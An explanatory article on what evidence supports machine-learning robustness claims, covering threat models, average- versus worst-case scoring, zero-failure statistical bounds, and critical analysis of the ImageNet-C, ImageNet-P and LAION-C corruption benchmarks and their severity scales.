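# Evidence for robustness claims: perturbations, invariants, threat models and corruption severity

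## What a robustness claim states

In machine learning, robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its input changes. The change may be accidental or deliberate. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) cites an accidental case, in which a program for detecting diabetic eye disease matched certified ophthalmologists during training but could not grade many of the photographs in a field study in Thailand because the lighting was poor. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) introduces the problem with a deliberate case, in which a small sticker on a stop sign can lead an image classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures, to label it a speed limit sign.

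The sentence "the model is robust" is incomplete because it does not specify the circumstances. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the definition in the international standard ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, under which a robust system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Testers must choose particular circumstances before they can test a system against this definition.

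A robustness claim needs four parts before anyone can check it. The first is a set of perturbations, which are defined changes to an input, such as added noise, a typo or a rewording. The second is the invariant, which is what should stay the same under those perturbations. The third is who chooses the perturbation and what access they have to the system. The fourth is the score, which is the rule for turning the answers into a number or a verdict.

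Freiesleben and Grote reach a similar list by analysing the concept. On their account a robustness *target* $T$ stays stable under changes to a *modifier* $M$, within a limited *domain* of changes $D_M$ and up to a *tolerance* $\alpha_T$:

$$d_T\big(T,\; T\,|\,do(M)=m\big) \le \alpha_T \quad \text{for all } m \in D_M$$

Here $do(M)=m$ means that someone sets the modifier to $m$, and $d_T$ measures how far the target then moves. For a program that reads chest X-rays, the target might be its accuracy, the modifier the X-ray machine, the domain three named machines, and the tolerance a loss of two percentage points. The definition doesn't specify who picks $m$, because "for all" covers every choice. In practice a tester can seldom try every $m$, so it matters a great deal whether the tester draws changes at random or searches for harmful ones.

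### Two invariants

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) defines two invariants for machine vision. Correctness preservation requires the system to perform at least as well on the changed images as on the originals, so the tester needs the true answer for every image. Prediction preservation compares the system's answer on a changed image with its answer on the original, so a tester can check it on unlabelled images. Since even a faint change may flip an answer or two, the paper requires only as much agreement as the system achieves on the least altered images.

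The correctness and prediction requirements can give different results, because a classifier can change an answer without changing how many it gets right. In the paper's own example, ResNet50, a standard image classifier, labelled three photographs of cars and six versions with altered brightness. It was right on one of the three originals and two of the six altered images, an accuracy of one third both times, so it met the correctness requirement. It failed the prediction requirement because it kept its original answer on only five of the six altered images, against all three of the least altered ones.

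What happened with six pictures can happen with a test set of any size. If a model answers only questions 1 to 50 of a 100-question test correctly before a change, and only questions 51 to 100 correctly afterwards, it scores 50% both times even though every answer changed. An answer that changes from wrong to right raises accuracy but counts as a failure of stability.

Stability alone is easy to achieve. A program that answers "2" to every picture of a handwritten digit never changes its answer. Hornischer proves that only programs of this sort can meet a strict enough demand for stability. Suppose the answer must stay the same within some fixed distance of every realistic image, and suppose that any realistic image can be morphed gradually into any other without leaving the realistic ones. Then a chain of realistic images, each within the fixed distance of the next, connects any image the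 program labels "2" to any other realistic image. Each image in the chain must have the same label as the one before it, so the program must label every realistic image "2". The morphing assumption is open to dispute, though Hornischer calls it intuitively plausible and goes on to a more general result without it. Whether or not the assumption holds, the right answer has to change somewhere, and a stability test cannot show whether the program's answer changes in the right place.

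A claim of correctness preservation also requires that the perturbation leave the true answer unchanged. If artificial fog completely hides a car, or rewording changes a question's meaning, the original answer no longer applies.

### Who chooses, and with what access

Unlike weather or careless typing, an attacker's changes are aimed at a system, so a claim about attackers needs a threat model, which states assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. This three-part division comes from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences. NIST (2025) uses nearly the same headings in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

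The attacker's goal may be to cause any error or one particular error. Someone who spreads malware, for example, wants a detector to pass a malicious file as harmless and gains nothing if it flags a harmless one. The attacker's capabilities are the changes they may make, such as altering each pixel by no more than a fixed amount. Capabilities may also include a query budget, which is the number of inputs the attacker may send to the system. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker knows the model's internals completely, to black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Black-box access varies too, since some systems return a probability for every possible label and others return only the label. Robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, as Carlini and colleagues point out, but the converse is not true.

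A threat model is useful even where security is not the concern, because it specifies which changes to the input a robustness claim covers. Without one, a critic can trivially refute the claim by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and a defender can make it impossible to refute by dismissing every failure as unfair.

### Average case and worst case

The choice of who picks the perturbation shows up in the mathematics as the difference between an average and a maximum. Write $f$ for the system, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its true answer and $\mathcal{D}$ for the source of the test examples. Let $C$ be a collection of corruptions, which are perturbations that imitate ordinary damage such as blur or fog, each with the frequency it has in the world. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper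 behind the image test set ImageNet-C, define average-case accuracy as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

In words: apply one corruption to the test inputs, note the share of correct answers, do the same for the other corruptions and take the average, weighted by frequency. For the stability of predictions they take a set $\mathcal{E}$ of small perturbations $e$ and replace the true answer by the system's own earlier answer:

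$$\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\mathcal{E}}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(e(x))=f(x)\big)\Big]$$

One minus this quantity is the share of inputs on which the answer changes, or the flip rate in the plain sense of the term. Hendrycks and Dietterich call that share the "flip probability". They use "flip rate" to mean a classifier's flip probability divided by that of their baseline, an older image classifier called AlexNet.

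For the worst case, Carlini and colleagues give the formula

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{x':\,d(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the original input $x$ and the changed input $x'$, $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed, and $L$ is the loss, a penalty for error (in the simplest case 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one). The maximum stands inside the average. The attacker therefore gets a fresh choice for every input. Hendrycks and Dietterich write adversarial robustness differently, as $\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\mathbb{P}(f(x+\delta)=y)$, with the minimum outside. Read literally, that attacker must find one change $\delta$ and add it to every input alike, which is a much harder task.

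These quantities can differ widely. For example, suppose 100 questions are each written in four wordings with the same meaning, and the model gets a different ten questions wrong in each wording. Then 40 of its 400 answers are wrong, but it gets no question wrong more than once.

| Rule for scoring the same 400 answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Average over the four wordings | 90% |
| The single worst wording, used for all questions | 90% |
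| The worst wording for each question | 60% |
| The best wording for each question | 100% |

If the model had failed on the same ten questions in every wording, all four rows would show 90%. An average of 90% can therefore mean that the model answers anywhere from 60% to 90% of the questions correctly in every wording. The average matters for people who ask each question once, in whatever wording occurs to them. They get a right answer nine times in ten if the four wordings are equally common. The share answered correctly in every wording matters when someone is free to rephrase until the model fails, because that person can get a wrong answer on 40 of the 100 questions.

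Language models complicate robustness claims because they often give different answers to the same input on different runs. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought? (2026)*, the experimenters altered a model's written reasoning partway through, let the model continue eight times from that point, and defined three standards of robustness: at least one continuation ends in the correct answer, at least five do, or all eight do. A model with five correct endings meets the first two standards but not the third. The study focuses on the majority standard because chance errors affect it less, and it found that the models were robust to every kind of intervention by that standard.

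### What random testing can show

To estimate an average, a tester can draw a few hundred or a few thousand perturbed inputs and take the mean. Rare failures escape this method. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion and a tester who runs a million random trials. The chance of seeing even one failure is

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^6}\approx 0.0009995$$

or just under 0.1%. The tester will almost certainly come away with a clean record, exactly as with a system that never fails. A deliberate search for bad inputs may do better, and this is one reason to run attacks even where no attacker is in prospect. But an exact search is usually beyond anyone's computing power. With four wordings a tester can try them all; with every permitted change to every pixel, an attack that finds nothing may simply have been a weak attack.

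A test with no failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for small $p$ gives roughly $3/n$, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after $n$ trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for $n$ above 30 to surgeons reporting series of operations without a complication.

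In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule to safety tests of language models, in which testers send prompts meant to draw out harmful responses. If none of 520 prompts draws a harmful response, the upper bound on the rate of harmful responses is 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, it is 0.14%. These assurances are modest, since a model that responds harmfully to one such prompt in a thousand would still have a 59% chance of giving no harmful response to 520. A tester would need about three billion trials without a harmful response to show that the rate is below one in a billion.

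The bound also depends on two conditions that robustness tests easily break, one of which is that the trials are independent. Prompts written from a common template, or as rewordings of each other, tend to succeed or fail together. By the standard correction that Kaur uses, 520 prompts in families of ten, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, provide about as much information as 270 independent prompts. The 400 answers in the example above are likewise not 400 independent trials. Kaur counts an attacker's campaign of a hundred attempts as a single trial when the attacker adjusts each attempt in light of the last.

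The other condition is that the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs to which the claim applies. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the two, a test with no failures places no upper limit on the failure rate in use. All the failures might lie among inputs that users send constantly but the test hardly ever draws, so more trials of the same kind would not help.

Every result therefore has a test scope, which is the set of systems, inputs, perturbations and attackers that the test covered. Applying the result outside that scope is extrapolation. In the example, the scope is one model, 100 questions and four wordings of each. The 60% figure is exact within that scope, but it may not hold for a fifth wording, a new question or the next version of the model.

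Deployment can expose failures that a test missed, even when the source of inputs stays the same, because it involves far more inputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, observe that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries would probably not appear in a test of a thousand, but would appear about a thousand times in a billion. They measure the probability, however small, that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries to the riskiest one in a larger set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and the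 misuse forecasts cover only attackers who do not adapt their queries to the model's responses.

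## ImageNet-C: a fixed set of image corruptions and how far its scores carry over

Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C in 2019, partly to stop researchers from choosing corruptions that their own model happens to handle well. It became the standard test of how image classifiers cope with ordinary damage. They took the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and corrupted each one in 15 ways, using Gaussian, shot or impulse noise; defocus, frosted-glass, motion or zoom blur; snow, frost, fog or a change of brightness; and a change of contrast, stretching of small regions, pixelation or JPEG compression. Each type has five severity levels, which makes 75 corruptions and 3.75 million test images. Where possible, the corruption also varies between images at the same level, so the fog, for example, differs from one photograph to the next.

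The invariant is the correct label. ImageNet-C is an average-case test because its images are fixed in advance and nobody searches for the corruption that would harm a given model most.

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to know how classifiers handle unseen corruptions, so they set a rule about training. An early version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), prohibited training on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version discourages it and asks researchers to state whether they did it. They may train on other distortions, such as uniform noise, and may crop and mirror images as usual. The benchmark includes four extra corruptions for development, one per category: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and altered colour saturation.

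Hendrycks and Dietterich saved every corrupted photograph in ImageNet-C as a lightly compressed JPEG, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. A tester who generates the noise in memory skips this compression and runs a slightly different test. For this reason, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested models on both the JPEG and in-memory versions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*.

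### Scoring against AlexNet

Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, the baseline, mislabels 92.3% of images with impulse noise, averaged over the five levels, but only 56.5% of images with altered brightness. The benchmark therefore divides a classifier's errors by AlexNet's. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption type $c$ at severity level $s$, the corruption error is

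$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. It measures error relative to AlexNet's, though it is easy to mistake for an error rate. On Gaussian noise, AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images and ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 80, so ResNet-50 misclassifies 80% as many, or about 71% of images. Across all 15 types, ResNet-50's average error rate is about 61%, whereas its mCE is 76.7.

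A classifier can get a low mCE just by being accurate in general. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts each classifier's error on clean images and compares only the losses:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

The paper prints this formula without the inner brackets, but its results match the formula only if the clean error is subtracted at every severity level. On Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's average error rises by 70.9 − 23.9 = 47.0 points, and AlexNet's by 88.6 − 43.5 = 45.1. The ratio is 1.04, which the paper reports as 104. Subtracting the clean error only once would give about 83.

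| Classifier | Clean error (%) | Mean corruption error | Relative mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |

DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean photographs but fewer on corrupted ones. ResNet-50 makes far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on both, but by the relative measure, corruption increases its error rate slightly more. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that from AlexNet to ResNet, classifiers had become more accurate but their robustness to corruption had hardly changed.

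The relative measure also has weaknesses. A classifier that gives every image the same label loses no accuracy under corruption, so it gets a perfect relative score of 0. The ratio is also overly sensitive where AlexNet loses little accuracy. JPEG compression lowers AlexNet's accuracy by only 17.2 points, so SqueezeNet, a small network that loses about 39.5, has a relative error of 229 on that corruption type. The same loss on Gaussian noise would have given it a relative error of 88.

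### What the average hides

Average-case robustness weights corruptions by how often they occur, but ImageNet-C gives all 15 types equal weight, so frosted glass counts as much as a change in daylight. Anyone who knows which corruptions a particular camera will encounter should reweight the results, which requires the scores for each type.

Accuracy on individual corruptions can change considerably while the average stays nearly the same. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports ImageNet-C accuracy for CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP averages 25.7%, ranging from 13.0% on Gaussian noise to 55.0% on brightness. TDA, a method that adapts CLIP while it is in use, averages 25.8%, but it lowers accuracy on Gaussian noise from 13.0% to 9.6% and raises accuracy on pixelated images from 33.0% to 38.8%. An operator with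 a noisy sensor would therefore do better without TDA, despite its slightly higher average.

Summing over severity levels also hides how a classifier's error changes with severity. A classifier that errs on 30% of images at every level gets the same corruption error as one that errs on 10% at the first three levels, 20% at the fourth and 100% at the fifth. If the corruption is fog, the second classifier is more accurate in light fog but gets every image wrong in the thickest fog.

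Later researchers have often dropped the sum over levels. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) reports results only at level 5 and cites five earlier works that did the same. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) also uses only level 5, on 5,000 of the 50,000 photographs, with the corruptions generated in memory. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 because the corruption at that level often hides the object. It uses level 4 of Gaussian and shot noise, the two types that lowered accuracy consistently across the models it examined. All three tests are called ImageNet-C, but their percentages can't be compared with one another, and none of them is a mean corruption error.

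### ImageNet-P: small changes, frame by frame

Hendrycks and Dietterich released a second set, ImageNet-P, to test the stability of predictions. Each photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames. In a translation sequence, for example, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame. There are ten kinds of perturbation, all mild. A sequence of $n$ frames has $n-1$ steps from one frame to the next. If the classifier's first choice changes at $k_i$ of the steps in sequence $i$, the flip probability over $m$ sequences of one kind is

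$$\mathrm{FP}=\frac{k_1+k_2+\dots+k_m}{m\,(n-1)}$$ For noise, where one frame does not grow out of the last, the comparison is with the clean photograph. When the picture gradually changed in scale, ResNet-18 changed its answer at 15.6% of steps.

Comparing the labels of neighbouring frames detects flicker better than a lasting change. Suppose a classifier switches from "dog" to "fox" at the second of 31 frames and never switches back. It has flipped once in 30 steps, or 3.3%, although 30 of the 31 frames have a different label from the original photograph.

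The two benchmarks can rank models differently, even though they come from one paper and use perturbations from the same four categories. VGG-19, an older network, has a higher mean corruption error than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but a lower mean flip rate (66.9 against 72.8, again with AlexNet at 100). It is therefore less accurate under heavy damage but more stable under light damage. Researchers still measure stability without labels. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) does so for CLIP and Meta's DINOv2 by comparing a model's internal representations of an image before and after a perturbation.

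### From artificial damage to new photographs

People who quote an ImageNet-C score usually care about performance on photographs that nobody has deliberately corrupted. Taori and colleagues tested how the two are related, using 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. (The paper's three groups of models, of 78, 86 and 30, add up to only 194, which probably doesn't affect the results.) They distinguish synthetic shifts, which alter existing images, from natural shifts, which use unaltered images from a different source. Their natural shifts include ImageNetV2, which repeats the original ImageNet collection procedure; ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes; and frames from videos.

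Accuracy in general gets in the way of the comparison. Take a model that falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on new photographs, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new photographs, but it also lost 14 points where the first lost 5. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a line, on a logit scale, through the results of 78 standard models with no special measures for robustness. The line gives $\beta(x)$, the accuracy to expect on the new photographs from a model with accuracy $x$ on the standard test. They define effective robustness as the excess over this expectation:

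$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

For ImageNetV2, the line fits the standard models almost perfectly ($r^2 = 1.00$ after rounding). A standard model's ordinary accuracy therefore predicts its accuracy on those new photographs, and an ImageNet-C score could add very little to that prediction.

For the other models, Taori and colleagues compared robustness to image corruptions with effective robustness on natural shifts. The correlation was 0.24 for ImageNetV2 and −0.01 for ObjectNet, but 0.61 and 0.52 for the two sets of video frames. The paper's summary, that robustness often transfers little or not at all from synthetic to natural shifts, fits the first two sets but somewhat understates the transfer to video frames. Some kinds of training on corruptions also helped on video frames. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images was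 6.3 points more accurate on one of the video sets than the same network without that training, though such gains did not recur across the other natural shifts. Taori and colleagues also acknowledge that a single corruption type may predict more than the average does. Brightness and Gaussian blur had higher correlations than most with shifts between datasets, but training on them did not produce a corresponding improvement.

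More, and more varied, training data helped most consistently, but in 2020 the gains were modest. The best model trained this way cut the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) then reported that CLIP, used without any training on ImageNet, reduced the gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%. The discouraging finding about natural shifts therefore applies to the models of its time. The finding about how well ImageNet-C scores predict accuracy under natural shifts has held up better. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a ranking of differently trained vision transformers that held on natural shifts did not hold on ImageNet-C, where a network trained from scratch scored 72.2% and a group trained to imitate another model scored about 71%. The from-scratch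 score comes from a single training run, and the paper suggests that the corruptions may interact with the images used in training.

### Training images that resemble the test

Developers often train classifiers on augmented images, which are copies altered by a program, for example by shifting or recolouring them. Several such schemes brought large improvements on ImageNet-C. To follow the benchmark's rule against training on its 15 corruptions, developers left out any alteration that was also one of them. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this is not enough. They trained networks on images made by overlaying shifted copies of a picture. The networks became better at recognising motion-blurred images, though they had seen no motion blur, because overlaid shifted copies look like blur. Training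 on altered colours did not bring this improvement.

To measure the resemblance they represent each alteration $t$ by $\phi(t)$, the average change that it causes in the last hidden layer of a trained network. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption $c$ is then the distance from the corruption to the *nearest* of a large sample $\mathbb{A}$ of the scheme's alterations:

$$d=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\big\|\phi(a)-\mathbb{E}[\phi(c)]\big\|$$

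They use the smallest distance rather than the average because a model can learn to handle a corruption even when few of its training images contain it. When they mixed impulse noise and motion blur in the training images, errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the images contained it. They also tried 512 augmentation schemes on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the benchmark with small images. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, meaning that errors tended to be lower when the training images were closer to the corruption. Brightness was an exception.

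They then built a second test set, ImageNet-$\bar{C}$. They took 30 new corruptions, chose the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, and set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would perform about equally well on both sets. They fixed this procedure before looking at how any augmentation scheme performed on the new set.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ (%) | Gain over ordinary training, ImageNet-C | Gain over ordinary training, ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ |
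|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, and AugMix, which blends several alterations, score about the same on ImageNet-C. On a new set of unfamiliar corruptions, AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage, while Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of it. The new set is not simply harder, because five models that do not rely mainly on augmentation did not consistently do worse on it.

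The evidence is good but has some weaknesses. One of the ten corruptions, a kind of noise made of dark pixels, looks much like impulse noise to a person although it is far from it by the measure, and all the schemes do well on it. Without it and one other type, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. Two types can therefore decide the result of a benchmark of ten, and the same must be true to some degree of a benchmark of 15. Mintun and colleagues also note that the four development corruptions of ImageNet-C resemble the test corruptions. Tuning a method on speckle noise and then testing it on Gaussian noise follows the rules but shows little about how the method handles new kinds of corruption.

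*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a small experiment whose results agree with this. Networks trained on blurred images improved on new blurred images but gained little or nothing on noisy ones, and the reverse held for networks trained on noise.

Resemblance may also explain the mixed results on natural shifts. Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness to an artificial corruption carries over only to real changes that look like it, though they did not test this on real photographs. If they are right, whether ImageNet-C predicts real-world performance depends on the kind of change involved.

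### When the training data come from the web

Developers who use augmentation know what they added to the training images, but since about 2021 many vision models have been trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images that nobody has looked through. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests such models on anything new. The ImageNet training photographs were mostly clean, so the blur and noise in the test were unfamiliar to models trained on them. The web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so a model trained on web images may do well on ImageNet-C because its training data included similar corruptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same warning about foundation models in general.

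They offer three kinds of evidence. First, they searched LAION, a very large public collection of captioned web images, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found pictures corrupted in those ways. This shows that the collection contains such pictures, but not how common they are. A few examples may be enough, though, as they were in the experiment with impulse noise.

Second, they compared difficulty. They built a new benchmark, also called LAION-C, from distortions that they expected to be absent from the web, and today's models did much worse on it than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes. Third, they measured how far each benchmark lies from LAION with the Fréchet inception distance. This treats the features that a network extracts from a collection of images as a cloud with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and compares two clouds:

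$$\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. The larger distance for LAION-C supports the argument, but the size of these distances is hard to interpret without the distance from LAION to undistorted ImageNet photographs, which would show how much of each comes from the distortions.

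A more direct test would train one model on web images and another on the same images with the damaged ones removed. None of the three kinds of evidence comes from such an experiment, and other results suggest that exposure to damaged images is only part of the explanation. CLIP was trained on web images and still averages only 25.7% in the ImageNet-C results quoted above. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, measuring how often initially correct answers turned wrong under six kinds of change, one of which was ImageNet-C. The best model, a DINOv2 trained on a curated collection, had a rate of 10.3%, slightly lower than that of models trained on about 155 times as many web images. Most CLIP models did worse than the size of their training sets would suggest.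 These results cannot isolate the effect of training on corrupted images, because they are averages over all six kinds of change and models with more data also tend to be larger.

LAION-C applies six distortions, each at five levels, to 273 photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, giving 131,040 images. Mosaic replaces tiles of the picture with small photographs of similar colour. Vertical Lines redraws the picture in short strokes. Glitched displaces strips of it and separates the colours. Luminance Checkerboard makes alternate squares lighter and darker. Geometric Shapes covers the picture with figures, and Stickers covers it with pieces of other photographs.

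Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, two general-purpose models from 2024 (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 19 people. The people worked in a darkened laboratory and gave 11,400 answers in total. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The best model got 67.5% right on average, the best person 55.2%, GPT-4o 54.1% and the average person 47.0%.

| Distortion | Best model (%) | Best person (%) |
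|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| Vertical Lines | 58.2 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 98.6 | 63.4 |
| Geometric Shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 35.7 |

The best model varies by row, and the models' lead comes almost entirely from the last three rows. Li and colleagues think some models recognise what remains of the background under Stickers, since hardly any of the object is visible at the higher levels. That is a real ability, but a model that infers "boat" from a patch of water has not identified the object behind the stickers, and it would fail on a boat in a car park.

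### Hard is not the same as new

A low score on LAION-C can have more than one cause, which is the same problem that its own argument reveals in ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that the distortions are unfamiliar. But they also tuned the five severity levels to run from nearly perfect performance down to chance, which is 6.25% with 16 classes, and the top level had to reduce either people or a mid-sized vision transformer to guessing. Distortions tuned this way will produce low scores whether or not similar images are on the web, just as a completely black picture is impossible to classify even though the web has many of them.

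Both benchmarks are new to models without web training, so these models can help show whether LAION-C is harder in itself. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet gets 19.9% accuracy on LAION-C, choosing among 16 classes. The ResNet-50 in the original ImageNet-C paper got about 39% on ImageNet-C, choosing among 1,000. The two networks were trained differently, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is wide and prior exposure can't explain it. LAION-C is much harder in itself, and how much of a web-trained model's extra trouble with it comes from unfamiliarity remains open. Mintun and colleagues addressed this problem by matching their new corruptions to the old ones in difficulty for a baseline model, and the same could be done for LAION-C.

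Some of the hardest images may also break the condition that the correct label survives the change. At level 5, Stickers cover about 92% of the object on average. To find out whether the distorted images could still be classified, Li and colleagues trained a large model on more than 336,000 images with exactly these distortions. Its accuracy on Vertical Lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, and on Mosaic from 45.2% to 80.6%, so most of the information is still there. On Stickers at level 5 it rose only from 8.1% to 14.3%. Either the information is nearly gone at that level or the training was too simple to find it. (The paper's two tables do not match on this model's starting point. For Geometric Shapes one has 64.4%, while the five levels in the other average 12.3%; for Stickers the figures are 24.6% and 45.4%. The figures for the other four distortions agree.)

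Researchers still often treat a drop in a model's performance on a set of images as evidence that the images are unfamiliar to it. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, does this for models whose training data are secret, where there may be little other evidence. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) uses a control to help rule out another explanation for poor performance. Its test images come from an image generator, so models might fail on them because they look artificial. The experimenters therefore also generated plain pictures of each class, and concluded from the results that the failures came from their deliberate edits and not from the artificial look.

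It is hard to test web-trained models on image damage that is both realistic and new to them. Damage that is common in the world is also common in online photographs, so these models have probably seen it in training. Damage they have not seen has to be strange, such as a mosaic of other photographs, which no camera produces. ImageNet-C still measures how well a model recognizes blurred and noisy images, which a camera operator needs to know, and this ability is no less useful if the model gained it by training on similar images. However, ImageNet-C can no longer show how web-trained models will handle a kind of damage they have never seen. LAION-C is better evidence on that point, but its distortions are very different from real-world damage such as fog.

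The two benchmarks rank models fairly similarly. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, Li and colleagues found a rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) of 0.66 between ImageNet-C and LAION-C. If there are no ties, the benchmarks agree on which model is better for about 83% of pairs and disagree for the other 17%.

LAION-C will become dated, as ImageNet-C did. Its images and code are public, and researchers have begun to generate more images with the same distortions. *Back to Source* (2026) applies all six to other datasets and documents that it uses a different pool of 5,000 photographs for the tiles and stickers. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C, but programs that collect billions of images from the web will not filter out its images in response.

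## What a severity level measures: people, image statistics and physical units

Each numbered severity level in ImageNet-C corresponds to a software setting, such as the thickness of simulated fog. Other benchmarks define their levels by how much an image measurably changes, by a physical quantity such as lost light, or by how well people perform on the corrupted images. The same images can rank differently under these measures, so "accuracy at level 3" means little unless the tester explains what the level measures.

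### Software settings

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, on 49 kinds of image alteration. Forty-two have low, middle and high levels, and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, are either on or off, which makes 133 settings in all. The levels are program parameters chosen so that the pictures look steadily worse. For example, brightness reduction uses factors of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and glass blur, which imitates frosted glass, uses blur widths of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3. The main results are averages over nine models on 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, where the models depend heavily on the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, where they depend on it much less.

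Glass blur at the low level lowered the models' accuracy on MMBench by 8.1 percentage points. Brightness reduction at the high level lowered it by 1.6 points, although the darkened picture looks far worse to a person. Nobody had matched the two types of corruption for difficulty, so this comparison alone doesn't discredit the scale.

It would be more serious if the order failed within a single type. To check this, Saxena and colleagues recorded a violation for each model and each of the 42 graded types if the low level did more harm than the middle one or the middle more than the high one. They also computed the rank correlation between level and harm.

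| Question set | Violations (%) | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 30.2 | 0.71 |
| MMMU-Pro | 56.1 | 0.34 |
| Three levels in random order | 83.3 | 0 |

The last row follows from the fact that five of the six possible orders of three levels contain a violation. The levels therefore carry information about harm, though not much on MMMU-Pro.

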